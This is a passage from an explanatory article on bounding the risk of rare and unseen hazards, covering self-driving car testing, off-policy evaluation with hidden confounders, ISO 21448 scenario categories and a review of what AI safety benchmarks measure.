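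The bound on total risk holds even if the tail is heavy. Waymo's count of serious crashes includes those caused by hazards nobody has named, so the upper bound of 0.029 per million miles covers all hazards together, provided that conditions stay the same. Engineers can't use it to work out what to fix, however. The bound is also less reliable for events that affect many cars at once. Koopman mentions power outages, hurricanes and earthquakes, any of which could confuse a large part of a fleet on the same day. Millions of miles driven without an earthquake, for example, provide no evidence about how the cars would behave in one.

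He considers remote assistants the industry's actual answer to rare events. They can supply answers that the car can't work out itself, but the car must recognize that it needs help, and the assistant needs enough information, time and control to give it. Assistants will also make mistakes that the car can't detect. When a factor is hidden from the car, recognizing the need for help is the hardest of these requirements to meet. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* likewise concludes that cars need a way to detect surprises.

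### Records of decisions made by people who saw more

Designers often want to use records of what people did to estimate how well a new policy would perform. This is called off-policy evaluation. It is risky when those people saw something that the records omit, because the omitted variable may have influenced both their decisions and the results. Statisticians call such a variable an unobserved confounder.

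In an invented example, 1,000 patients have records that look identical. Doctors treated 500 of them, and 400 of those recovered. Of the 500 they did not treat, 350 recovered. A simple comparison predicts that treating everyone would raise recovery to 80 percent and treating no one would lower it to 70 percent. But the doctors may have noticed frailty that the records didn't show and treated mostly the stronger patients, who would have done better anyway.

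Sensitivity analysis starts by assuming a limit on this influence. Let Γ (capital gamma) be the largest factor by which the unrecorded variable could change the odds of treatment between two patients with identical records. At Γ = 2, for example, doctors might treat 41 percent of frail patients and 59 percent of strong ones. The range for treating everyone then follows in three steps:

1. Among the patients who received the treatment, the odds of recovery were 400 to 100, or 4 to 1.
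2. If the other 500 had received it, their odds could have been lower or higher by a factor of at most 2. They would lie between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, which is a recovery rate between 66.7 and 88.9 percent.
3. Averaging each of these with the 80 percent observed in the first group gives a worst case of 73.3 percent and a best case of 84.4 percent.

| Assumed limit Γ | Recovery if doctors treat everyone | Recovery if doctors treat no one |
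|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 80% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 76.4–82.9% | 65.4–73.9% |
| 2 | 73.3–84.4% | 61.9–76.2% |
| 5 | 62.2–87.6% | 50.9–81.1% |
| No limit | 40–90% | 35–85% |

Treating everyone is better even in the worst case if Γ is below about 1.7. Above that, the two ranges overlap, and the doctors' hidden knowledge could explain the whole difference.

The records can't show which row applies. They contain the same 400 and 350 recoveries whether the doctors chose at random or could tell who was frail. More patients would therefore make the ends of each range more precise without narrowing the choice of Γ. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) recommends choosing Γ with expert help, for instance by asking the doctors who made the decisions. The doctors may know what they paid attention to.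 A factor they didn't notice usually causes no bias of this kind, because it couldn't influence their choices unless it was linked to something they did notice. But if such a factor is rare, its effects may be missing from the records.

The problem grows quickly with several decisions in a row. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect. A hidden coin toss determines whether the outcome is good and also makes one of two actions slightly more likely at every step. With Γ = 2, the decision-maker picks action 1 59 percent of the time if the coin is heads, which means a good outcome, and 41 percent of the time if it is tails.

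| Decisions in a row | Estimated chance of a good outcome if the agent always takes action 1 | If it always takes action 0 | Truth for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 50% |

These are the estimates from unlimited data. Someone who took action 1 ten times in a row almost certainly had a coin that showed heads, so the action looks nearly perfect in the log even though it is useless. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable if a hidden variable can influence every decision.

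Records can give useful bounds if we assume that an unrecorded variable influences only one decision, at a known point. One example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient arrives, unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure may affect whether doctors give antibiotics at once, but after that the staff follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

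They tested this in a simulator with up to five treatment decisions per patient, where they could set the hidden influence. At a true Γ of 5, their method confirmed that giving antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which scales every result up or down by Γ, could confirm this only up to 1.75. In a second simulator, of speech therapy for children with autism, the ordinary estimate favored the worse of two treatment plans at a true Γ of 2. The new method showed that hidden influence of that size could account for the apparent advantage.

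Both tests were simulations, and the bounds are correct only if the assumption of a single influenced decision holds. The method also needs logs in which people sometimes did what the new policy would do. Namkoong and colleagues found that this requirement becomes a problem beyond about ten steps, because few past patients will have received the same long sequence of treatments that the new policy would choose. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops bounds for decisions that continue indefinitely. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) studies cases where past decision-makers saw the whole state but the new policy sees only part of it, as when designers evaluate a driving agent on records of human drivers.

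### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Car makers have a standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Traditional safety engineering deals with parts that break, such as a rear camera that freezes. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but meet conditions their designers did not expect (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) links the growing concern about such hazards to driverless cars' increasing complexity and their reliance on AI.

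The standard sorts scenarios into four groups, a scheme that Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, also describes.

| Scenario | Example | What developers try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | A parked car in an unusual color | Confirm that it is harmless |
| Known, hazardous | An ambulance approaching from behind | Change the design until the risk is acceptable |
| Unknown, hazardous | A repaired beacon that makes a flying robot hit a wall, before anyone has thought of it | Search for it in road tests, simulations and incident reports, and move it to the known group |
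| Unknown, not hazardous | A harmless event that nobody has considered | Nothing in particular, though a search may reveal it |

"Known" here means known to the developers, not to the agent. Developers can't list the scenarios in the third row, but they can try to show that such scenarios are rare. The rule of three bounds how often unknown hazards cause failures, if all the assumptions described above hold.

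Most of the detailed work still concerns hazards that someone has identified. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticizes the terminology of industry safety standards for this emphasis and for assuming that a human supervises the vehicle. A supervising driver can respond to a hazard that nobody has identified, but an unsupervised car has to handle it alone or recognize that it needs help.

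Developers can also limit exposure by declaring an operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system may run. For a self-driving car, it might specify certain streets, a maximum speed and no snow. This can reduce the risk from a factor the car can't observe, as long as that factor tends to occur with something observable. Suppose a car without an ice sensor encounters ice on 1 trip in 10,000. If 98 percent of those trips fall on days with a forecast below 3°C, and such days account for 5 percent of all trips, keeping the car parked on those days reduces the rate to about 1 trip in 475,000.

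A narrower domain also reduces what the test record has to cover, because miles on dry roads are good evidence about a car that drives only on dry roads. But a domain can exclude only conditions that someone has named, and the car or its operator has to detect when those conditions arise. A construction site can appear overnight on a street that was inside the domain. Waymo's recalled cars drove past ramp closures, even though a closure marks a kind of boundary.

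### What safety benchmarks for AI models test

AI developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks that aim to measure safety. They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk and whether people understand it well enough to have verified how it leads to failure.

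| Category | Definition in the review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Verified hazards that people actively monitor | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that people anticipate but do not fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Risks that are understood in theory or in other fields but overlooked in AI safety tests | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Entirely unforeseen behavior, with no earlier sign of it | 2 |

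Of the two benchmarks in the last row, the one by Perez and colleagues uses test questions written by language models, which revealed failures the researchers had not predicted. The other, LLMArena, places several agents in a shared environment, where their interaction can produce behavior such as herding.

These categories also describe what people know rather than what an agent's model contains, so the count of two benchmarks does not measure how often tests reveal blind spots. The count is low partly because of how the categories are defined. Nobody can write a fixed question about an unforeseen behavior, and once an open-ended test has found one, later tests for it belong in another row.

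The sample is large but not random. Yu and colleagues searched major AI conferences and preprints for keywords, then read benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, at about 160. They continued to 210 to make sure. One researcher classified each benchmark and another checked it. Yu and colleagues advise reading the exact counts as signs of a trend, which is reasonable, since known knowns would still be by far the largest category if a few benchmarks were moved.

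Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out. Most also report a simple pass or failure rate, which doesn't show how often users will encounter the failure. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 81 percent of harmful test requests about sexual content and 85 percent of those about violence or extremism. It looks about equally safe on both, but sexual content was more than seven times as common as violence or extremism in a large collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the topic is gives about 115 exposures to sexual content and 12 to violence or extremism per 10,000 requests.

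The rule of three applies to a perfect score too. A model that passes all 300 questions in a benchmark could still fail on up to 1 percent of similar requests, or 10,000 a day if it receives a million of them daily. The bound doesn't cover kinds of requests that the benchmark leaves out.
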